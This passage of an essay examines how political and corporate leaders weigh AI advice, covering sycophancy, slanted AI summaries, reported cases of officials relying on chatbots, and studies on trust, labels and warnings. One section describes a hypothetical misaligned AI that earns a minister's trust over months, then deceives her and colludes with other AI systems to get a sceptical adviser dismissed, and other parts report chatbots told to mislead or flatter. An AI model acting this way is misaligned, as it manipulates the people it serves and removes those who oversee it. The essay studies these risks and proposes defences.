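One possible explanation is that leaders discount what contradicts them and keep what confirms them. An executive could then dismiss a warning about her strategy but remember a compliment on it. This would fit the finding by Park, Westphal and Stern that flattered executives heard as much bad news as others but were slower to change a failing strategy. It would also fit the finding that Danish councillors read figures more accurately when they liked the result. *Source Credibility and Persuasion* similarly proposes that people may want to strengthen their views when a message supports them and defend those views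 when it doesn't, though the paper concerns trusted speakers rather than powerful listeners.

The advice experiments could not have revealed this pattern, because their standard measure only works when the adviser disagrees. If the minister estimates £100 million and her adviser gives the same figure, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the weight of advice is undefined. Researchers drop such answers, as Tost and colleagues did, so the experiments don't measure how agreement affects powerful people.

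In the final study by See and colleagues, average confidence rose from 3.47 to 3.88 out of 7 after people saw the advice. It rose about as much in those who felt powerful, although they had hardly used the advice. See and colleagues suggest that powerful people may have felt surer because they had stood firm. If so, even advice that a leader rejects can make her more confident. But the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so a second look at the question might have had the same effect.

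The puzzle may have a simpler solution. The experiments on advice measured estimates of prices and weights, while the research on chief executives measured their opinions of themselves. People could easily be stubborn about their estimates and sensitive about their self-image without favouring agreement in general. The participants in Chan and Sengupta's writing exercise needed flattery less, and if powerful people resemble them, they may not be especially keen on praise either.

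Discounting disagreement can also be reasonable. A minister who has studied a bridge for three years has good grounds for her estimate, so an adviser whose figure is far from hers is more likely to be wrong than one whose figure is close. Discounting becomes a bias if she gives more weight to one of two equally reliable advisers because she likes what that adviser says.

### An adviser that disagrees and one that agrees

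Suppose the minister wants to build the bridge, so a low cost is good news. She starts at £100 million. One AI system estimates £80 million and another, equally reliable, estimates £120 million. If she gives the welcome estimate a weight of 0.5, she moves to £90 million. If she then gives the unwelcome one a weight of 0.1, she moves to:

90 + 0.1 × (120 − 90) = £93 million

The two systems' estimates averaged out to her first estimate, yet her final estimate is £7 million lower. Balanced advice would therefore not be enough to keep her judgment balanced.

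The hypothesis predicts that leaders will move less than other people towards the view of an AI adviser that disagrees with them. An adviser that agrees should make leaders at least as confident as it makes others, and perhaps more so. Sycophancy would then be a particular problem for leaders, because the system would keep giving them the advice they are least likely to discount. Making an assistant more honest would help less than one might hope, since a leader could ignore its objections and still accept its praise.

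If powerful people ignore advice because they are confident, a leader should listen even less to an AI system that praises her before disagreeing with her. Tost and colleagues instead suggest that advisers could make their advice more effective by first affirming the leader's knowledge, because she would then feel less threatened, but they did not test this. If praise works like a feeling of power, the work by Briñol and colleagues suggests that it would reduce her attention most when it comes before the advice, while praise afterwards would strengthen whatever she had already thought.

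None of these studies tested the hypothesis directly. Researchers could run the same experiment on leaders and ordinary citizens, asking each person to estimate the cost of a project they support and then randomly showing them an AI estimate 20% higher or 20% lower than their own. Everyone would see the same record of the system's past accuracy. If the hypothesis is right, leaders will favor the welcome, lower estimates over the unwelcome, higher ones more strongly than citizens do. Some participants should see an estimate identical to their own, and for them researchers would measure changes in confidence instead of changes in the estimate.

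The experiment would also need questions in which the leaders have no stake, to separate the effect of power from the effect of having a stake. A minister who has promised voters a bridge might resist bad news about it because of her promise, and a citizen with no power might do the same after making that promise. If leaders discounted welcome and unwelcome advice equally, they would simply be stubborn, and would be less exposed to an agreeable AI system than the evidence on flattery suggests.

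## How AI reaches leaders and what it has done to their judgment

A leader's tendency to discount or welcome AI advice matters only if the advice reaches her. She might consult a chatbot herself, or read a brief that her staff wrote with one. She might also get AI-written letters from fictitious voters. Cases from 2025 and 2026 show that AI does reach people at the top of governments. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because many became public only after something went wrong or someone talked to a journalist.

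### Leaders who consult chatbots

Some leaders are open about using AI. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he uses AI tools, according to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025). A senior American general has said that he and "Chat" have become "really close lately". Neither statement shows whether AI has changed a decision.

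In October 2026 *TIME* reported that President Donald Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk the previous December. According to an official who was there, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. The reported answer, quoted in a letter to Trump from House Judiciary Democrats (2026), was that Maduro was a "deeply unpopular dictator" and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. A few weeks later Trump ordered the military operation that captured Maduro. Exiled Venezuelans did celebrate, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

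The story rests on anonymous officials, and the letter comes from Trump's political opponents, who sent it days before the midterm elections to demand that the White House preserve its exchanges with chatbots. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, calls the demand a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House. According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), no evidence shows that Grok determined the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok, so the answer may only have made him surer of something he already wanted to do.

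AI could influence leaders even if it only repeated what they already believe. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may amplify leaders' biases by presenting their own assumptions back to them as objective analysis.

Grok's success was also weak evidence that it is a good adviser. Maduro's unpopularity was well known, so a mediocre adviser would probably have given the same forecast. The question left out harder matters, such as who would govern Venezuela afterwards. Musk, who had an obvious interest in impressing the president with Grok, was also in the room.

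### Staff who use AI

A leader who never uses a chatbot can still get its answers through her staff. Legislators' staff use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. In January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and that leading models would soon run on every classified and unclassified network in the department.

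House Judiciary Democrats describe a 2026 case in which the US military received an intelligence report alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military took the report for ordinary intelligence and was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

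Other uses are trivial. In November 2026 an aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. The government said it had not used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026), but outsiders cannot easily check this.

In the most thoroughly investigated case, supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend their team's November 2025 match at Aston Villa in Birmingham because a local safety group had advised Villa to give them no tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. A police report to the group mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

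Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, looked into it and reports in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that one interviewee traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, had repeatedly denied to Parliament that his force had used AI. He then admitted in a letter to MPs that it had, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The force suspended Copilot, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), and Guildford later stepped down.

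Despite that headline, the invented match did not lead the safety group to impose the ban. The group gave its advice on 16 October, after spoken briefings that did not mention the match. After public criticism, the chair asked for a written report so that the group could consider the question afresh. That report, dated 24 October, included the match, which may therefore have helped to keep the ban in place. The match may also have influenced the police earlier, since Cooke thinks the inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

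Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the invented match to AI. Several of the others exaggerated the fans' behaviour at an earlier match in Amsterdam. The report accused them of throwing members of the public into a river. Dutch police said one person had ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown in. Cooke concludes that the police showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already expects. MPs who examined the case could not rule out that political pressure had also played a part, according to Sky Sports' *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*.

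So AI's error added little to a case that people had already slanted. But nobody stopped the error, although anyone could have checked West Ham's past fixtures in a minute. The force's intelligence unit had not vetted all the material, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

### Letters from voters who don't exist

Politicians also learn about the world from letters, emails and social media. Operators who post in bulk to make an opinion look popular can now use AI to word each message differently. In early 2026 an AI-written post by a supposed whistleblower at a food delivery company fooled hundreds of thousands of people on Reddit.

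A legislator's office that receives 500 different letters about one bill may find it hard to tell which came from real constituents. It can ask for addresses, but senders can make those up. Influence through fake letters is the hardest kind to document, because a successful fake looks like ordinary mail. It would work best on a leader who already misjudges the public. Most foreign policy leaders did so in surveys by Kertzer, Busby and colleagues.

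### True statements that add up to a false picture

Inspectors could identify the invented match because it was false. A slanted selection of true findings is harder to catch. Suppose a minister starts out thinking that a policy is as likely to work as to fail. Researchers have produced ten independent and equally strong findings, five for the policy and five against. Each finding in favour doubles the odds that it will work, and each one against halves them. If the minister reads all ten, she ends up where she began:

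2⁵ ÷ 2⁵ = 1, or even odds

Now suppose she reads an AI-written summary that includes all five findings in favour but only two of those against:

2⁵ ÷ 2² = 8, or 8 to 1

She now thinks the policy has an 89% chance of working. The summary contains only true statements, and it looks fairly balanced because it mentions some opposing evidence.

| Findings against the policy in the summary | Odds that the policy works | Probability |
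|---|---|---|
| 5 | Even | 50% |
| 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 0 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Leaving out even one finding makes a large difference, which is a particular problem for leaders because what they read has often passed through several offices. If an analyst, a department head and the minister's private office each use AI to shorten the brief, and each lose just one more finding against the policy, the minister will be at 8 to 1.

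A reader could correct for the slant by assuming that most of the missing findings went against the policy, but only if she knew which way the summary was slanted and roughly how much it left out. Real findings also overlap, so she should not double the odds five times for five studies that used the same data.

A ratio of five to two, with 71% of the findings supporting the policy, is not extreme. It falls between the shares of supporting points that Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots gave. Their standard chatbot still improved people's choices, perhaps because people already knew the arguments on their own side, but a minister reading about an unfamiliar policy doesn't have that advantage.

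The AI summaries in the JANUS experiments rarely left anything out, but each had only six facts to cover. A ministry's evidence on a large project might contain hundreds, and any short summary has to omit most of them.

### What happened when executives asked ChatGPT

The most direct evidence on AI and leaders' judgment comes from a study by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), published in *Research*. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, consulted either ChatGPT or their peers, and then forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

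The researchers suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends and that the executives treated it as an authority. ChatGPT also lacks the caution people feel when they imagine a price falling. People in a group, by contrast, may restrain one another.

Research on AI's own forecasts supports the point about trends. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models expected recent stock movements to continue, although individual stocks that have just risen tend to fall back. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow, which made the forecasts look more certain than they were. Green pointed out that models make these mistakes even though they can explain the relevant findings from behavioural finance. Better prompts reduced the reliance on past returns only modestly, according to Markus'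 Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026).

If this is what misled the executives, they picked up the adviser's bias by asking for help, without anyone trying to persuade or flatter them. Their response also makes it harder to rely on the idea that powerful people ignore advice. They had already committed to a number, which should have made them more stubborn, but they still changed it.

The loss of accuracy is the weakest part of the result, because everyone forecast the same stock over a month. That makes the experiment closer to one test of accuracy than to 300. Suppose the first forecasts average $140, then the ChatGPT group moves up to $145 and the peer group moves down to $137. The peer group is more accurate if the price turns out to be $135, but the ChatGPT group is more accurate if it turns out to be $150. The change in confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend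 on what the price did next.

The experiment also had no group that forecast twice without consulting anyone. People might grow more optimistic just from taking a second look at a rising share price. In that case, ChatGPT would have added less optimism than it seemed to, and the peers would have removed more.

Business experience did not reliably protect the executives in the experiment from being misled. No ordinary citizens took part, so the experiment cannot show whether executives are easier or harder to mislead than other people. The model also dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may forecast better.

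### Trust in an assistant that keeps being wrong

An executive who consults ChatGPT every day has many chances to find out how good it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from such experience. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it.

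In the first four conversations, the AI was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. The table shows how many students adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| Students' view of the fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
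|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who never learned the answers trusted a very inaccurate assistant about as much as a perfect one (the gap in the last row could easily be due to chance). Those who learned the answers became more careful, but even after the AI made four errors in a row, 61% of the unsure students still switched to its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

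Students relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, though the researchers had expected them to start out wary and become more trusting. Their reliance dropped mainly when they saw the AI fail. A leader may likewise believe an assistant before it has given her months of good advice.

A known good record still makes an AI more persuasive. In the third row, the AI had been right four times, and the students knew it. It then talked 67% of them out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, compared with 38% of students who had no feedback on an AI with the same record. Feedback thus protects people from an adviser that is usually wrong, but it can leave them more exposed to one that is nearly always right. Trump's reported reaction to Grok looks like a small example of this, since events quickly confirmed what it had told him.

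In another experiment, students relied more on AI advisers than human ones (83% versus 65%), and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, though the researchers did not vary it independently. Students who enjoyed thinking hard about problems resisted best.

Students also had trouble distinguishing the AI's mistakes from deceit. Those who saw it fail repeatedly realised that it was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been told to mislead them. In fact, the researchers had told it to mislead them. A leader who makes the same misjudgment might treat sabotage as a software fault.

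The participants were undergraduates who earned course credit for puzzles, and the first set of conversations lasted little more than a minute on average. A minister has more at stake and can ask someone else, but she may have even less chance to learn from experience. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know, and that many political questions never get a decisive answer.

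### Could a trusted AI steer a politician?

In January 2026 some people who work on AI safety extended this concern about trust to misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. They argued that such a system could use that trust to steer politicians without being unusually eloquent.

Suppose an AI system's goal is to get a minister to dismiss an adviser who distrusts AI. For months it gives her excellent advice. She ignores one warning, about a flaw in a bill, and the flaw turns out to be expensive, so she learns to take its warnings seriously. By now the system also summarises her reports, sorts her mail and helps her staff.

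After a hundred true claims, a minister's AI system tells her that an adviser is working against her. Her chief of staff, using his own AI assistant, has noticed something similar. A think tank has published an AI-assisted report that criticises the adviser's record. The minister asks her system for the best defence of the adviser and gets a poor one. Several sources now seem to agree, though all depend on AI, and she has no more reason to check this claim than she had to check the earlier ones.

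The argument requires only that AI occasionally sway a minister on a decision that matters, not that it be able to convince her of any claim, however absurd. To prevent this, she would have to be on her guard every day.

This scenario rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely and is trying to deceive them, perhaps because a hostile state has tampered with its training. It also assumes that different AI systems work together instead of exposing one another, and that nobody has introduced safeguards. Current evidence supports some steps in the scenario. Students trusted an AI with a good record when it was wrong about a physics puzzle, and a selective summary can mislead without containing anything false. But a student changing their mind about a puzzle is very different from a minister dismissing a colleague.

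**Human advisers are often biased too.** Generals may exaggerate military threats, experts tend to think their own subject deserves more attention, and some advisers have political loyalties. Politicians trust some of these people too much and others too little, yet democracies have survived. On this view, an AI adviser would be one more imperfect source. It would become a much bigger problem only if leaders could no longer follow the issues even with help from rival advisers, and if doing nothing became disastrous. Companies might also take more care over what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI is safe.

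Defenders of the argument answer that an AI adviser would have far more reach than a human one. A biased economist can mislead one ministry, but other ministries have different economists. Suppose a government has 20 ministries, each with an adviser who has a 10% chance of pushing the same bad policy. If the advisers judge independently, the chance that more than half of them push it is less than one in a million. If all 20 ministries rely on a single AI model that gives everyone the same answer, the chance is 10%.

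Leaders with human advisers have done much of the important thinking themselves. They could ask who was telling them something, what that person wanted and who disagreed. An AI system that chooses what a minister reads and drafts the objections to that material takes over part of this work. The minister may not be able to opt out, because colleagues who trust good AI advice will get more done.

The two sides are closer than they appear. The critic who raised the comparison with human advisers accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AI if it became good enough at strategy, but he thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. They still disagree about how capable AI has to be before leaders defer to it, and whether the result would be worse than anything human advisers could cause. Defenders pointed to a series of smaller decisions that might do great harm together,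 such as dismissing the people who would have noticed a problem, rather than to a single disaster.

Whether democracies cope with leaders' use of AI depends on the institutions around the leader. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that there is no simple way to monitor whether a president is using AI well, so the more powerful people are, the more they need a network that holds them to account. In the football case, journalists, MPs and inspectors formed such a network and exposed the errors in the police report, but the first newspaper article to question it appeared on 23 November, 17 days after the match. Such networks often find errors only after a decision has taken effect, which is much less reassuring if the decision is a military strike.

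A related objection is that societies adapt to new forms of manipulation and resist them. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that a few people have taken over whole countries despite such resistance, so a capable AI might do the same through human allies. This argument relies heavily on the people who succeeded. The essay accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, but suggests that an AI could back many allies at once and drop the ones who made no progress.

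The essay also argues that the heads of AI companies would be the first targets, because anyone who influenced them would also gain influence over systems that people use everywhere. They are likely to expect AI to turn out well and to think highly of something they helped to create. This is speculation, but it fits the evidence that people examine welcome conclusions less critically. However, these executives employ people to look for faults in their models, and most ministers have no equivalent staff.

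## What could make leaders less exposed

Ministers who have no staff to check their AI systems for faults can still protect themselves by learning to read AI advice more critically, changing how they gather advice, or having their offices set up the systems differently. Researchers have tested most of these measures only on ordinary volunteers, and one of the few they tested on politicians made them more biased.

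### Labels and disclosures

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to AI. Labels are easy to add, but they seem to do little to reduce AI's influence.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. On average, support for the policy rose by almost 10 points out of 100. The AI label made no difference compared with no label. The effect was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. Among older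 participants the difference was about 3 points, which may matter for leaders because they are often older.

Some earlier studies found that labels mattered more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought AI had written them. But how persuasive people judge an argument to be does not always predict whether it changes their minds.

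*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. A third group saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions, which told it what position to argue for, how to persuade people, and to hide that it was doing so. That group moved only 6.3 points.

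Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to AI, so a label would have told them nothing new. That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also made no difference among the Americans who read a message, and only 31% of those who read it unlabelled thought AI had written it. People may care less about who wrote an argument than about what the writer wants from them.

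A minister's office could apply this by requiring every AI-written brief to include the instructions that staff gave the AI system. In the JANUS experiments, giving the AI an institutional role and a goal was enough to slant its summary, and a minister who had read the instructions would at least know which way to correct. But the British participants learned that the chatbot had orders to conceal its aim, which would put most people on guard. Disclosing more ordinary instructions may have less effect, and the effect may fade once people see such notices every day. A dishonest sender can also misstate the purpose, and the instructions won't reveal slants that nobody intended, such as the tendency of AI models to expect rising share prices to keep rising.

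Disclosure also has a drawback for honest senders. Participants who read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An official with good evidence might decide it is safer not to mention AI.

### Warnings about sycophancy

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

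Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. Neither clearly made them less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection. A minister who has read a warning might wrongly think she has allowed for the flattery.

The warnings had similar estimated effects on perception and influence. They lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, but only the first effect was statistically significant. The warnings may therefore have had a small benefit that the study could not confirm. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, that benefit would be only about 0.2 standard deviations.

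The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and validated as before. Shoppers in Chan and Sengupta's research similarly discounted a store's flattery but kept the good feeling it gave them. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects themselves.

### Training people to resist

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a more active approach. Participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers, and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward, and in doing so saw how models learn stereotypes and emotional appeals. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

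Each of the 274 participants then talked with one of three persuasive chatbots. The first asked for a charity donation, the second asked for money for no particular cause, and the third promoted certain hotels. The participants knew they wouldn't really have to pay.

| Chatbot's aim | Persuaded, control group | Persuaded, trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no particular cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
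| Choice of a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

None of the three differences was statistically significant on its own. The combined difference was only just significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds. Without that adjustment, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. In the money scenario, 11 people in each group agreed to pay, and the percentages differ only because the trained group was larger.

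It is also unclear why the training worked, if it did. The training raised participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Participants may have been more alert because they had just been thinking about manipulation, and that alertness could wear off within days.

The training didn't noticeably make people feel immune to AI influence, but they were already confident without it. The control group rated their ability to prevent AI from influencing their everyday decisions at an average of 5.4 out of 7.

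One incidental result was that people who often negotiated, sold things or promoted ideas at work were more likely to give in to the chatbots. This is only a correlation, but it is discouraging for politicians and chief executives, who do these things constantly. It does not support the idea that practised persuaders are better at seeing through persuasion.

### The cost of distrust

Making people distrust an AI system reduces its influence, but it can also make them reject good advice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus of academic economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the consensus view in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A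 stronger version of this message also showed the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely abandoned their original view fell from 34% to 22%. Participants who saw this warning wrote and argued more, so they weren't just ignoring the chatbot. Both political warnings had a larger effect than a general notice about AI bias.

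The researchers told Democrats that the model leaned Republican and told Republicans that it leaned Democratic. The two claims contradicted each other, but people in both parties became harder to persuade. An aide who wanted a minister to ignore a sound cost estimate could likewise tell her that her political opponents had built the system that produced it.

Whether distrust is worth its cost depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI system contradicts a minister 100 times and is right 80 times. If she follows it 60% of the time, whether or not it is right, it corrects 48 of her mistakes and causes 12 new ones. A warning that halves its influence would prevent 6 of those new mistakes but lose 24 corrections. That is a good trade only if following bad advice is more than four times as costly as missing good advice. In general, distrust pays when:

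share of contradicting advice that is wrong > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is how many times worse it is to follow bad advice than to miss good advice. For a routine spending decision, *k* might be close to 1, so a minister should distrust a system only if it is wrong at least half the time when it contradicts her. For a military strike, *k* might be 9, so she should distrust the system if it is wrong in more than 10% of such cases.

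The calculation assumes that distrust reduces the effect of good and bad advice equally. A better safeguard would help leaders tell the two apart. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that having the system explain itself didn't help people do this. They had 320 people predict things like whether a student would pass a course, using AI predictions that came with or without explanations. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their predictions more accurate.

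### Changing how leaders get advice

Writing down a judgment before asking for advice takes almost no effort. It prevented most of the errors in Deutsch and Gerard's simple line task, but it did not stop the executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia from becoming overconfident.

The record may be more useful afterwards. If a minister's office keeps her first estimate, the advice and her final estimate for each decision, the office can calculate her weight of advice and check whether she moves further towards welcome figures than unwelcome ones. However, she may treat her first estimate as a position to defend, especially if colleagues have seen it.

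Talking with peers can also help. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found in 2019 that it reduced confirmation bias among policy experts in international organisations, and the executives who discussed Nvidia with peers became more accurate. But leaders who choose their own advisers may choose people who will agree with them.

McDonald and Westphal (2003), in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, studied whom 241 chief executives of large American companies asked for advice on strategy. The study focused on advisers at other companies, many of whom confirmed the chief executives' accounts. When a company was doing badly, its chief executive turned more often to friends and to people from the same industry or a similar professional background, and less often to others. Chief executives who relied on these advisers then changed their strategies less, and their companies did worse three or four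 years later. Advice from acquaintances and people with different backgrounds was generally associated with more strategic change and better company performance.

The study is observational, so consulting friends may not be what keeps chief executives from changing course. An executive who has already decided against change might seek out friends because they will support her. McDonald and Westphal controlled for whom executives had consulted in the previous year, and found that advice-seeking did not predict performance over the next two years. This makes it less likely that the results merely reflect old habits, but it doesn't show that making chief executives consult strangers would improve their decisions.

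*Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (McDonald, Khanna and Westphal, 2008) links how companies are governed to whom their chief executives consult outside the company, and links that choice of advisers to better performance. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes a study in which chief executives of struggling companies turned to internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight.

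McDonald and Westphal also note that chief executives are often reluctant to consult their own directors when results are poor, possibly because they fear looking indecisive. Consulting an AI assistant avoids that embarrassment, so a leader may be most tempted to rely on one when her strategy is failing. If it is sycophantic, it will reassure her as a friend would. Outsiders might challenge her more, but they know less about her organisation, and she may have to tell them things she would rather keep private.

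Leaders can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group proposes. The advocate can raise arguments that the leaders may have overlooked. But because the advocate would object to any plan, the fact that they object isn't evidence that this plan is bad.

An official who really disagrees provides an argument and shows that someone who knows the subject is unconvinced. The official also breaks the group's unanimity, which greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. Unlike Asch's students, though, an official has a career to protect, and may keep quiet unless the minister asks for written opinions before giving her own and sometimes promotes people who have disagreed with her.

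An AI system can play devil's advocate at any hour, and it doesn't risk a career by disagreeing, as a human adviser might. But if it also wrote the original advice, it may overlook the same problems again.

### Making leaders justify their decisions

Politicians regularly have to explain themselves to committees, journalists and voters. Having to give reasons often makes ordinary people think more carefully, so researchers expected it to make politicians less biased too. They tested this on 889 Danish councillors in the 2014 survey and then on members of the public.

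Participants compared satisfaction with a public and a private provider of elderly care. Some knew they would have to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who disagreed. The table shows estimates of how often participants correctly identified the better provider.

| Group | Had to justify the answer? | Correct when the figures most opposed their views | Correct when the figures most supported their views |
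|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | No | 57% | 92% |
| Politicians | Yes | 44% | 98% |
| Public | No | 32% | 83% |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% |

When politicians had to justify their answers, the effect of their views on those answers rose from 35 to 54 percentage points. Among the public, the same requirement reduced the effect from 51 points to 34. The reduction among the public fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was significant.

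The politicians did put in effort. In a related experiment, those who had to justify their answers spent about a fifth longer looking at the figures, though they may have used the time to build a case. The increase in bias came from councillors with at least five years in office, while those elected only a year before showed no increase. The experienced councillors tended to cite the figures when they liked them and turn to other considerations when they didn't. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that political experience can make people better at defending their views without making them better at judging evidence.

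The councillors in the Danish experiment had to defend their answers rather than explain how they reached them. A parliamentary committee could instead ask a minister what she had read, whether AI had written any of it, and who had disagreed. She would then have less reason to twist the evidence and more reason to look at both sides beforehand. This alternative is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

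Keeping a record would at least help other people find errors. In the football case, the chief constable told Parliament that his force had not used AI. A list of sources could have shown before then that the invented match came from Copilot. Keeping records also adds paperwork, which a busy official might ask an AI system to write.

Outside scrutiny can also change what politicians say. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2015 that American state legislators who received letters about the political risks of making false statements were less likely to get a negative rating from fact-checkers. This is encouraging because it concerned real statements by serving politicians, though it doesn't show that their private judgment improved.

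### Changing the AI system

Changes to the AI system don't depend on a tired minister remembering to be careful. The simplest change is to its instructions. Naveed and Fain's model kept more of its correct answers when told to put accuracy before agreement. But users liked that version least, so a minister might ask her staff to switch it back.

Companies can also train models on better ratings. In the example based on the work of Shapira and colleagues, strong training raised a model's agreement with a false belief from 20% to 66% because raters preferred agreement in 60% of comparisons. If more careful raters preferred it in only 40%, the same training would give odds of:

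0.25 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.03, or agreement about 3% of the time

A modest change in what raters of AI models reward could make a large difference. But raters have to know when agreement is unwarranted, which is easy for arithmetic and hard for a question such as whether voters will accept a pension reform. A company that penalised all agreement would produce a model that contradicts people even when they are right.

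Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could present several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think through a problem before giving any view. The AI interviewer in Argyle and colleagues' experiments worked somewhat like this, and it was often the least persuasive version. This approach would make an assistant slower to use, and a minister with ten minutes before a vote may not want to answer questions first.

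Developers also publish rules for their models, including rules about honesty and flattery. Outsiders can test a model against these rules, but publishing them doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them, especially if the developer doesn't check for sycophancy before release, as happened with GPT-4o.

A minister's staff can test an assistant by asking it for the cost of a reform in two separate conversations, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. If the estimates differ, the assistant is probably tilting its answers towards the user's views. Staff should run the test first on an account with no record of the minister's views, then on her own account, because an assistant with a record of them may answer differently.

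A ministry can also limit how much it relies on one AI system. Governments rarely let a single official choose the evidence, write the advice and review it, but an AI assistant can easily end up doing all three. Giving the review to a second model helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. A human reviewer who goes back to the original sources takes longer. The delay would not be worth it for most decisions, but it usually would be for those the leader can't reverse.
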